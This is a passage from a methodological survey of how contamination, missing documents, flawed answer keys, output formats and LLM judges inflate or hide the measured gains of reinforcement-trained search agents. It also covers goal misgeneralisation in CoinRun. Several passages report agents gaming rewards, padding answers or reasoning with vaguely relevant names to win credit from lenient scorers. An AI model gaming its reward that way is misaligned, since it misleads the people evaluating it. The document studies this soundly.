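Wu and colleagues also examined whether contamination can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right, its score on MATH-500 still rose. To test the model on problems it could not have seen, they built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The expressions take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate.

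The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. They used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,588 scores about 0.5. It gets none of the first half of the score because it is off by more than 1, but nearly all of the second half because the relative error is tiny.

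On 5-step and 10-step expressions, only the correct reward steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains under random rewards came from retrieving memorised solutions.

That explanation cannot account for every such gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of another open model, OLMo-2, with random rewards and tested them on newly generated problems. In one set of 16 runs, the best run's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random text. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without that instruction no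 run exceeded 23%. They suggest that training can activate abilities the model already has but does not reliably use. A gain under random rewards is therefore not enough to diagnose contamination. Exact completion of a test question is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to explain in any other way.

A case from long-document question answering shows how hard the distinction can be to draw for a single answer. *ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemAgent, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to read a long text in segments and keep notes. One question asks which filmmaker was known for animation, Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green. MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the answer key but not the text it had been given. Zhang and colleagues call "Levni" a typo in the key, and if they are right, the agent had probably seen the key. But if "Levni" is a fuller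 form of the filmmaker's first name, the agent could have learned it from any article about him. Either way, the spelling did not come from the text, but it made the answer correct under exact-match scoring.

### Searching or confirming

RandomCalculation avoids contamination because a program can produce endless new sums. New search questions are harder to make because their answers must exist in real documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures how much agents depend on memory in an existing benchmark, then introduces a new benchmark based on recent facts.

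BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing sessions. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. Scores from a single attempt would be lower, but these are high for questions that are supposed to need the web.

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes these scores mainly to broad knowledge, but contamination could also contribute. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, the fewest of the open models tested, yet its closed-book score is about twice that of models three to seven times larger. If the scores reflected only broad knowledge, the larger models would probably score higher. MiniMax may have trained the model on BrowseComp questions or similar material, although differences in how the researchers prompted each model could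 also have affected the scores.

The next experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document collection. Annotators have marked the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed those documents and let the agents search the rest. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | No tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
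|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model tested did worse with a search tool that could not find the evidence than with no search tool. According to *LiveBrowseComp*, agents guess an answer from memory and search to confirm it, then go wrong when the search doesn't confirm it.

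The fall could also come from the documents left in the collection, which included "hard negatives" that look relevant but do not contain the answer. An agent that remembers the right name may drop it after finding several plausible pages about someone else. In that case, misleading documents would be overriding the agent's memory, which is a different weakness from depending on memory. Repeating the test with only irrelevant documents would show how much of the fall comes from the hard negatives.

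The prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt might withhold an answer it could not confirm, which would be the right behaviour for many users. The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% is too large and too consistent to dismiss, but confirmation-seeking, decoys and caution could all contribute to it.

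The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In the fragrance question, if the agent writes "Britney Spears" in its reasoning before any passage has mentioned her, the key information in a later query about her birthplace came from the model. For every model tested, more than half of queries were of this kind, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

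The low use of evidence is more worrying than where the queries come from. People also search by forming a hypothesis and checking it, and a hypothesis may come from reasoning about the clues rather than remembering the answer. The rise in later rounds may be partly because the questions that last that long are often ones where earlier searches found nothing, which leaves the agent with few leads except its own ideas.

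### Questions too recent to know

The new benchmark has 335 human-written questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from sources such as news, film, sports and software-security databases, and the researchers filtered out widely reported events. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026, given clues about the names of its two production companies. Reviewers discarded a question if older pages could replace all of its recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

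Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table gives the average scores over four attempts, in percent, when the models could search the live web.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
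| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* describes the falls in score as roughly 25 to 40 points. That fits nine of the eleven models, but the two DeepSeek models' scores fell by less. The average fall is about 29 points.

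To check that the new questions were not simply harder, the researchers asked people to answer questions from both sets using only web search. Participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is a good control, but people and agents can find different things difficult. For example, agents read pages through automated tools, which may handle small or very new sites badly.

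Answers that the models already knew cannot explain the whole fall. Of the six models with a published closed-book score on BrowseComp-Plus, five fell by more points than that score, even though it counts the best of four attempts. Kimi-K2.5, for example, knew at most 19.7% of the answers but fell by 30.1 points. Partial knowledge could explain the rest, because a model that recognises one clue can start its search much closer to the answer. Trouble searching for very recent pages could also explain it, and the published scores do not separate these two causes.

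The claim that older rankings no longer reliably predict performance is also too strong. The same three models lead both BrowseComp and the new benchmark. The rank correlation between the two is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but much of that difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without that model, the correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is about 0.92, calculated from the scores in the table.

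This kind of benchmark also becomes outdated quickly. Its facts date from early 2026, so models trained since then may have learned them, and anyone can download the questions from Hugging Face.

### Whether training improves the queries

The LiveBrowseComp experiments show that search scores depend on what a model already knows. None of them compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how much of a gain from training depends on that knowledge. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured directly whether training improved the queries.

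They trained Qwen3-8B with four methods and ran the resulting agents on 2,000 questions with marked supporting documents. At each step, they also gave the search history to the untrained model and asked it to write the next query. They compared how many of the supporting documents each query found (evidence recall) and how many of its results repeated earlier ones (overlap). All figures in the table are percentages.

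| Training method | Exact match | Evidence recall, untrained | Evidence recall, trained | Overlap, untrained | Overlap, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 63.98 | 41.73 | 37.23 | 7.87 | 4.20 |
| GiGPO | 63.50 | 40.00 | 49.58 | 7.64 | 10.48 |
| IGPO | 66.08 | 43.62 | 43.09 | 36.02 | 40.15 |
| Tree-GRPO | 59.50 | 42.55 | 39.76 | 8.66 | 26.51 |

"Search-R1" here means Jin and colleagues' method of rewarding only the final answer, applied to a newer model. The other methods also give credit to individual steps. GiGPO, for example, compares steps that different rollouts took from similar situations. It was the only method that raised evidence recall. Its agent's recall was 12 points higher than the Search-R1 agent's, but their answer scores were almost the same. Answer scores alone would not reveal this difference in how the two agents search.

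The fall from 41.7% to 37.2% does not prove that the Search-R1 agent became worse at searching. The untrained model had the trained agent's earlier searches to work from when writing each query, and it was explicitly instructed to write the next one. The trained agent also repeated fewer documents, so it may have traded some recall for exploring new directions. Nor does the experiment show that the agent answered from memory instead. Zhao and colleagues did find that answering from memory was rewarded during training, because agents correctly answered many training questions whose supporting documents were missing from the collection.

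Some researchers try to prevent models from answering test questions from memory. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, split a search agent into one model that breaks up the question, another that searches, and a third that writes the answer. For the third role they chose Qwen3-32B over stronger models such as DeepSeek, which might answer from memory. They report that Qwen3-32B's low score without retrieval confirmed that it was not relying on memory. They also dropped 256 of their 4,125 test questions because the first model had answered them without searching.

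These precautions reduce the influence of memory but do not remove it. An agent may search for something it already knows, so the remaining questions can still include familiar ones. The first model's queries can also pass on what it knows. If it knows that Britney Spears launched "Curious", it can immediately search for where she was born, and the answering model will see both the query and the result. Cai and colleagues found that a stronger first model raised exact match by about 11 points, which they attribute to better decomposition of the questions. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model knowing more of the intermediate facts.

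### When memory counts as a skill

For someone who wants to know where a singer was born, an answer from memory is as good as one from a search, and faster. If a paper claims only that training helps a model answer more questions correctly, gains in recall count towards that claim. These gains can even be fully out-of-distribution, since in Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on one dataset improved recall of different facts in another.

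Knowledge also makes search more efficient. An agent that suspects the right answer can check it with one query instead of working through a chain of clues. A test that excludes all prior knowledge would not measure this ability. Experts search better than novices in their own field for a similar reason.

A paper that presents the same gain as evidence of better searching is misleading, because recall and search help with different questions. Suppose training raises an agent's score from 40% to 50%, and all ten points come from recalling facts more reliably. That improvement will help users who ask about well-known people and places, but it won't help a company search its private records, because those records were not in the model's training data.

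## Missing documents, faulty answer keys and unfamiliar formats

Memory can make an agent look better at searching than it is, but faults in a test can hide its ability. The document it needs may be missing, the answer key may omit a correct answer it gave, or the scorer may be unable to read its output. These faults lower scores, but they can either shrink or inflate the measured gain from training, depending on whether the trained agent or the untrained model loses more points.

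### Missing documents

In their study of whether training improves queries, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether agents could have found the evidence they needed. HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue mark the documents that support each answer. The researchers looked for these documents in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most search-agent studies use, and 295,331 were missing. Of the study's own 9,000 training questions, 3,321 (37%) depended on evidence that no search could return.

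They call these questions unanswerable, yet the agent they trained with the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once in eight attempts. On 831 questions, all eight attempts were correct, which gave GRPO no training signal. The other 866, about 10% of the training set, had both correct and incorrect attempts. For these, the update favoured the correct attempts, even though none could have found the marked evidence.

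Zhao and colleagues attribute these correct answers to guesses from memory. Luck probably contributed too. Eight random guesses at which of two films came out first will include at least one right answer 99.6% of the time. Some facts may also appear in articles that the annotators did not mark.

The researchers then added the missing documents to the collection, and trained and tested four methods on both versions. The table gives average exact-match scores (in percent) on 4,125 questions.

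| Method | Tested on repaired: trained on repaired | Tested on repaired: trained on original | Difference | Tested on original: trained on repaired | Tested on original: trained on original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.49 | 43.69 | 5.80 | 39.89 | 36.15 | 3.74 |
| GiGPO | 47.23 | 44.11 | 3.12 | 37.76 | 36.86 | 0.90 |
| IGPO | 49.12 | 43.70 | 5.42 | 40.54 | 36.44 | 4.10 |
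| Tree-GRPO | 44.63 | 42.57 | 2.06 | 35.60 | 35.76 | −0.16 |

Testing on the original collection substantially understated the agents' ability. The first agent in the table scored 9.6 points lower on the original collection than on the repaired one. Most of the loss came from 2Wiki, where its score fell from 70.55 to 45.95. It lost about 7 points on HotpotQA and 6 on MuSiQue. The repair did not target PopQA, where the agent lost less than 3 points, or Bamboogle, where it gained 2. Someone comparing scores on the original collection could easily mistake the effect of 2Wiki's missing documents for poor transfer. The missing documents may also help explain why, in the original Search-R1 experiments, RAG scored lower on 2Wiki than the same model did without any documents.

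The repaired scores may be somewhat higher than they would be with a complete encyclopaedia, because every added document is needed to answer at least one question.

Missing documents also shrink the measured differences between agents. Agents trained on the repaired collection outscored those trained on the original by an average of 4.1 points when the test used the repaired collection, but by only 2.1 when it used the original. Searching better gives an agent no advantage on a question whose evidence is missing. Zhao and colleagues compare trained agents only with one another, not with the untrained model, but the measured gain from training should shrink in the same way.

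The ranking of methods also changed. Search-R1 came first when training and testing both used the repaired collection, and third when both used the original. The change in spread matters more than the change in order, because the four methods were 4.9 points apart on the repaired collection but only 1.1 points apart on the original, where sampling error alone could reorder them.

Training on the original collection lowered each method's score by 2 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues say that this drop is larger than the differences between training algorithms, but that is true for only two of the four methods. When they removed the unanswerable questions from training, scores with the two collections differed by at most about a point, so the unanswerable questions caused the drop.

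Removing those questions recovered only part of the loss. On the repaired collection, agents' scores averaged across the four methods were 43.5 after training on the original collection, 45.9 after training on only the answerable questions, and 47.6 after training on all 9,000 questions with the documents restored. Training on unanswerable questions therefore seems to have harmed the agents, and removing those questions also took away useful practice. The differences are small and apparently come from single training runs, so it is uncertain how much each effect contributed.

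### Right answers that the key rejects

Exact match also rejects correct answers that the key's author did not think of. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, collected answers from several search agents and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Their examples include "five" and "5", "2001 fiscal year" and "fiscal year 2001", and a politician's full name and her initials. If the key lists only one of each pair, the other scores 0. F1, which counts shared words, gives full credit for the reordered year but still nothing for "5". (The researchers behind *PaperSearchQA* added synonyms to their keys for this reason.)

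Answering in whole sentences lowers scores more. *s3* (2025), which trains search agents on a small number of questions, cites a response ending in "United States was Barack Obama". Exact match gives it 0 because the answer key is "Barack Obama". On yes/no questions from BioASQ, an untrained 14-billion-parameter Search-o1 agent scored 74.9% when a judge checked the meaning of its answers and 0.2% under exact match. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 0.2% must reflect the form of the answers, not their content.

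Some questions have several valid answers. 2Wiki's answer key gives Constantinople as the place where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died, but an agent may answer "Çırağan Palace", a building in that city. MuSiQue includes a question about who owns a singer's record label, but the singer recorded for more than one.

To find such questions, Zhang and colleagues took answers from five trained search agents and kept those that differed in meaning from the answer key. Four commercial language models then checked whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, and an answer counted as a valid alternative if at least three models agreed that they did. The share of test questions with a valid alternative was 19.7% in MuSiQue, 14.7% in PopQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions, 11.1% in HotpotQA, 8.6% in 2Wiki, 8.0% in Bamboogle and 7.0% in TriviaQA.

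These shares are rough. The method misses alternatives that none of the five agents produced. It also accepts some doubtful ones, although two of the researchers agreed with 96 of 100 sampled alternatives. For example, one question asks who counted Islamic philosophy's most influential figure among the greatest thinkers. The method accepted a scholar who, in the retrieved passage, calls a different philosopher arguably the most important of the last four hundred years, which is a weak match for the question.

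Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent to give more than one answer when the evidence supports it. Across the four multi-hop sets, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 under exact match and 62.7 when another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged the same answers. The 14-point difference mostly reflects wording rather than ambiguity, because the judge also compares answers with the key. It should accept "5" for "five" but still reject a valid answer that differs in meaning from those in the key.

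Their score, AnsF1, combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's answers that the agent gave):

$$\mathrm{AnsF1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score also rewards hedging. Suppose the key has one answer and an agent has two candidates, each with a 50% chance of being right. Giving one scores 0.5 on average, while giving both scores 0.67 every time, because precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. Zhang and colleagues trained an otherwise similar agent to give single answers, and it scored 44.4 under exact match. Some of the other agent's 4-point lead may come from hedging on questions that have only one correct answer.

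Ambiguous questions can make the measured gain too small or too large. If the answer key rejects the same fraction of valid answers from both models, the gain shrinks. But training on similar questions may teach an agent which valid answer annotators tend to choose, such as the city rather than the building, which would raise its score without making its answers more correct.

### Outdated and wrong keys

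An answer key can also become wrong as the world changes. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out questions whose answers can change over time and searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. The key was out of date for 37% of these questions in TriviaQA and 24% in Natural Questions. Such questions make up only 2.2% of TriviaQA and 10.2% of Natural Questions, so the outdated keys affect about 0.8% and 2.5% of all questions, respectively.

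An earlier paper, *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), reports that 48% of answers changed between 2018 and 2021 in SituatedQA, a re-annotated subset of Natural Questions. SituatedQA was meant to study questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks, so the 48% does not apply to Natural Questions as a whole.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model without search gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the old answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this happened on 12.4% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, or 1.3% of the whole set. Even that is probably too high, because together with their other figures it implies that the model knew the current answer to half of the questions whose answers had changed but to only 8% of the rest. Errors in matching answers are a more likely explanation.

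Outdated answer keys cause fewer scoring errors when the documents are equally old. An agent that follows a 2018 copy of Wikipedia will often give the 2018 answer, which the key accepts, while an untrained model that gives a newer answer from memory gets no credit. Training an agent to rely on its documents would then inflate the measured gain from training, but by no more than about 0.8 points on TriviaQA and 2.5 points on Natural Questions. On the live web, relying on documents would instead lower the trained agent's score.

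Outright annotation errors are harder to count. Zhang and colleagues' data gives a rough ceiling for their 49,938 training questions from MuSiQue, 2Wiki and Natural Questions. Five agents made 16 attempts each, and for 86.8% of the questions at least one of the 80 attempts matched the key in meaning. The other 13.2% must include most questions with a wrong key, along with questions that were too hard or whose documents were missing. (An agent that had memorised a wrong key in training could still match it.)

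### Tool calls and answers the software cannot read

An agent may also know what to search for but struggle with the format of the request. Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the same models with two formats. In the Hermes format, the model writes a structured function call, which Qwen's developers had already taught it to do. In the Search-R1 format, it puts the query between two markers described in the prompt. The table gives average exact-match scores on the repaired collection.

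| Method | Qwen3-8B, Hermes | Qwen3-8B, markers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.49 | 42.40 | 45.20 | 39.60 |
| GiGPO | 47.23 | 45.44 | 44.58 | 41.21 |
| IGPO | 49.12 | 42.87 | 33.77 | 38.13 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.63 | 44.87 | 41.81 | 41.26 |

Changing the format alone moved Search-R1 from best to worst of the four methods on Qwen3-8B. The familiar format usually helped, but it made no real difference to Tree-GRPO and lowered IGPO's score on the older model by 4 points. A base model that had not learned function calls could not write them reliably, and its training failed completely.

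These scores do not show how the format affects the gain from training, because that depends on how well the untrained model performs in each format. If the untrained model often writes requests that the software cannot run, training can produce a large gain just by correcting those requests.

Something like this seems to have happened with the small base model that failed to chain searches in the original Search-R1 experiments. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added a reward for correct format. With λ set to 0.2 for this model, the reward was:

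| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

The 3B base model's average over the seven usual test sets rose from 30.3 to 38.9. Its Bamboogle score rose from 8.8 to 32.3, while its score on the mostly single-hop Natural Questions rose only from 40.6 to 42.8. The model could evidently learn multi-hop searching from the same questions once it received some reward for writing valid requests.

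The format reward also narrowed the gap between training algorithms. For the 7B base model, PPO led GRPO by 8 points without the reward (43.1 to 35.0) and by 1.4 with it (43.4 to 42.0). But both 7B instruct agents scored slightly lower with the reward, perhaps because they could already follow the format.

An agent can also find the answer but fail to return it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put the decisive passage in the prompt of Nemotron, an open model, and still let the model search. In 19 of 51 attempts, it used up its search budget and returned no answer. Their scorer read only a line beginning "Exact answer:" and gave no credit if that line was missing.

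Training can easily teach an agent to stop searching and fill in the answer line, which will raise its score without making it any better at searching.

### When a strict key inflates the gain

Training changes how agents phrase their answers. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared three scoring rules as rewards. Exact match led to shorter responses, while a rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer led to long responses with irrelevant text.

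*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the opposite, that an exact-match reward encouraged the model to write excessively long answers to improve its chance of including the right one. This cannot work if the whole answer has to equal the key, so the rule was probably closer to R1-Searcher's more lenient one. In both cases, the agents learned to write the kind of answer that earned reward.

An agent trained with an exact-match reward therefore learns to give a bare name or date, which the untrained model has not practised. Zhang and colleagues scored both kinds of system by exact match and with the Qwen2.5-32B judge, so their results show how much this difference can matter. The table gives the 7B Search-R1 agent's gains, in percentage points, over two untrained baselines. IRCoT prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and searching.

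| Test set | Gain over RAG, exact match | Gain over RAG, judged | Gain over IRCoT, exact match | Gain over IRCoT, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +9.0 | −1.3 | +21.8 | +0.1 |
| TriviaQA | +3.0 | +0.5 | +10.3 | +2.9 |
| PopQA | +6.0 | −1.8 | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| HotpotQA | +11.3 | +8.6 | +12.9 | +0.3 |
| 2Wiki | +13.9 | +10.6 | +18.1 | +2.1 |
| MuSiQue | +13.7 | +14.3 | +12.6 | +12.0 |
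| Bamboogle | +21.6 | +16.8 | +18.4 | +4.8 |
| Average | +11.2 | +6.8 | +15.1 | +3.1 |

By this judge's scores, the trained agent is no better than RAG on the three mostly single-hop sets. Its average gain over IRCoT falls by about four fifths, and a large gain remains only on MuSiQue. The Natural Questions result fits the earlier suspicion that much of the agent's advantage on that dataset came from learning how its annotators phrase answers.

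The source of an exact-match gain can be worked out by splitting the score in two. Let q be the share of questions that a system answers correctly in substance, and a the share of those correct answers that exact match accepts. The exact-match score is then qa, and the gain of a trained agent (1) over a baseline (0) is

$$q_1a_1-q_0a_0=(q_1-q_0)\,a_0+q_1\,(a_1-a_0)$$

The first term measures the gain from more correct answers, and the second measures the gain from answers that fit the key better. If the judge is right, IRCoT answered 65.5% of Natural Questions correctly and the trained agent 65.6%. Exact match accepted 40% of IRCoT's correct answers and 73% of the trained agent's, so nearly all of the 21.8-point gain comes from answers that fit the key better.

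On MuSiQue, the trained agent's gain over RAG is about 14 points by either measure, but only because two errors of similar size happen to cancel out. The agent raised the share of correct answers from 15.7% to 30.0%. Exact match accepted only 40% of RAG's correct answers, and at that rate the improvement adds just 5.7 points to the exact-match score. The agent's better fit to the answer key adds another 8.0.

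As in the original Search-R1 results, the baselines use the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the trained agent's scores match those of the Search-R1 agent trained from the base model. A clean test would give the starting model the same prompt and search tool as the trained agent, and score each of them both ways.

### Judges that disagree

Judged scores are only as reliable as the judge, and two judges rate the same methods quite differently. Chen and colleagues also compared their trained agent with IRCoT, but used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their exact-match scores are close to Zhang and colleagues' for the same systems, so the two sets of answers were probably similar.

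| HotpotQA | IRCoT | Chen and colleagues' agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, Chen and colleagues | 30.3 | 43.5 | 13.2 |
| Exact match, Zhang and colleagues | 30.3 | 43.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 52.1 | 63.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B as judge | 62.0 | 64.4 | 2.4 |

The judges give the trained agent nearly the same score, but their scores for IRCoT differ by 10 points. The agent's average gain over IRCoT on the four multi-hop sets is 18 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the same as under exact match, but just under 10 with Qwen2.5-32B. Whether exact match inflates the gain depends on which judge scores IRCoT correctly, and people would have to read a sample of IRCoT's answers to find out.

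Qwen2.5-32B may be too generous to long answers that mention the right name among others, but GPT-4o-mini could equally be too strict with IRCoT's answers. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) describes another judge that was similarly too generous during training. This judge, a language model, gave partial credit when an agent's reasoning named the right people or things. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with vaguely relevant phrases, and the judge gave it credit for names it had not mentioned. The researchers went back to exact matching of names.

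The multi-hop gains hold up under both judges. Chen and colleagues' agent beat RAG on the multi-hop sets by an average of about 18 points under exact match, 20 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 17.5 when Qwen2.5-32B did. This supports the view that training teaches something useful about multi-hop questions. The single-hop gains have less support, since they almost disappear under the one judge that scored them.

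Exact match is also more reliable for comparing two agents with similar training, because both have learned the answer key's style. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports both scores for two Search-R1 agents that differ only in whether training included a format reward. The agent trained without that reward led by 2.1 points under exact match (38.5 to 36.4) and by 2.3 when a model judged the answers (49.2 to 46.9). In Zhang and colleagues' results, the 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the multi-hop sets by 6.7 points under exact match and 7.2 with the judge. The scoring rule matters most in comparisons between trained and untrained agents, which measure what training added.

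## Tests that change the tools, documents or task

An agent can answer new questions correctly using a method that works only under its training conditions, and a test that keeps those conditions will not reveal this. A well-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts each level at the far left, and the coin is always at the far right.

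In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They had learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Both behaviours earn the same reward when the coin is at the end, as it was in training, so testing on any number of new levels of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

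Even with the coin moved, the raw score can overstate how well an agent pursues it, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

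Slightly more varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect them anywhere in the level.

A search agent's training also has fixed features, such as a single encyclopaedia and a single retriever. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it still collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned no reward. The search agent's unneeded third query about McComb may be a similar habit.

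### Five environments

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models in five text environments, one at a time, and tested each agent in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a set of questions with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). Each has its own commands. SearchQA accepts only "search" and "answer", while ALFWorld has 13, including "heat" and "slice".

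The first experiments tested transfer from easy to hard tasks within an environment, with difficulty defined by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training that model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, a gain of 60.1 points, compared with 64.0 points from training on the hard tasks themselves. In SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, about two thirds of the gain from training on hard questions. Most of the difficulty in WebShop is presumably in operating the shop, which works the same way for every task.

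Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each agent's score and the untrained model's. The first five columns of figures are for the 7B model.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average of other four, 7B | Average of other four, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 | +6.3 |
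| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 | +1.4 |

The 7B agents gained an average of 41.5 points in their own environment and 3.4 in the others. The gap was largest for the 3B agent trained on ALFWorld, which gained 78.6 points there and 4.9 elsewhere. The conference version of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, replaces "weaker transfer" in the abstract with "unstable transfer". The new phrase describes the table better, because the small averages combine changes ranging from −18.3 to +18.5 points.

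Training on SearchQA improved performance more in WebShop than in SearchQA itself. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA picked out the key details. But no agent trained elsewhere, at either model size, gained more than 2.2 points on SearchQA. An agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and getting the same results.

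Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to several differences between the environments. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they argue that the agent came to depend on this list and then failed in WebShop, which has none. They think skills transfer easily to TextCraft and BabyAI because these need little background knowledge. In their view, ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to because both reject any invalid command and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, answers every such command with "Nothing happens."

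These explanations are plausible, but the study's data do not fit them all. The study lists the same environment properties for TextCraft and ALFWorld, including strict checking of commands, sparse rewards and no need for world knowledge. Yet every 7B agent trained elsewhere improved on TextCraft, while two of the four got worse on ALFWorld.

The account of BabyAI also does not explain why the 3B agent trained there improved on WebShop by 13.1 points. The 7B agent's fall is probably not due to chance, though, because Xi and colleagues saw similar drops when they gave other agents further training on BabyAI. The TextCraft agent's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0, and the ALFWorld agent's fell from 34.3 to 25.7. The larger model may come to depend on the list while the smaller one does not, but nobody has tested this by removing the list from BabyAI.

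### Training environments that preserve other skills

Liu and colleagues asked which training environments least reduce an agent's performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They started from two versions of the model, one after brief reinforcement learning on WebShop and the other after a supervised warm-up. Of the 18 scores in environments not used for training, 16 fell.

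Xi and colleagues found small average gains. Liu and colleagues' results may differ because they had already trained their models on some of the test environments, so the models had recently learned skills that they could lose. The two studies also used different model families.

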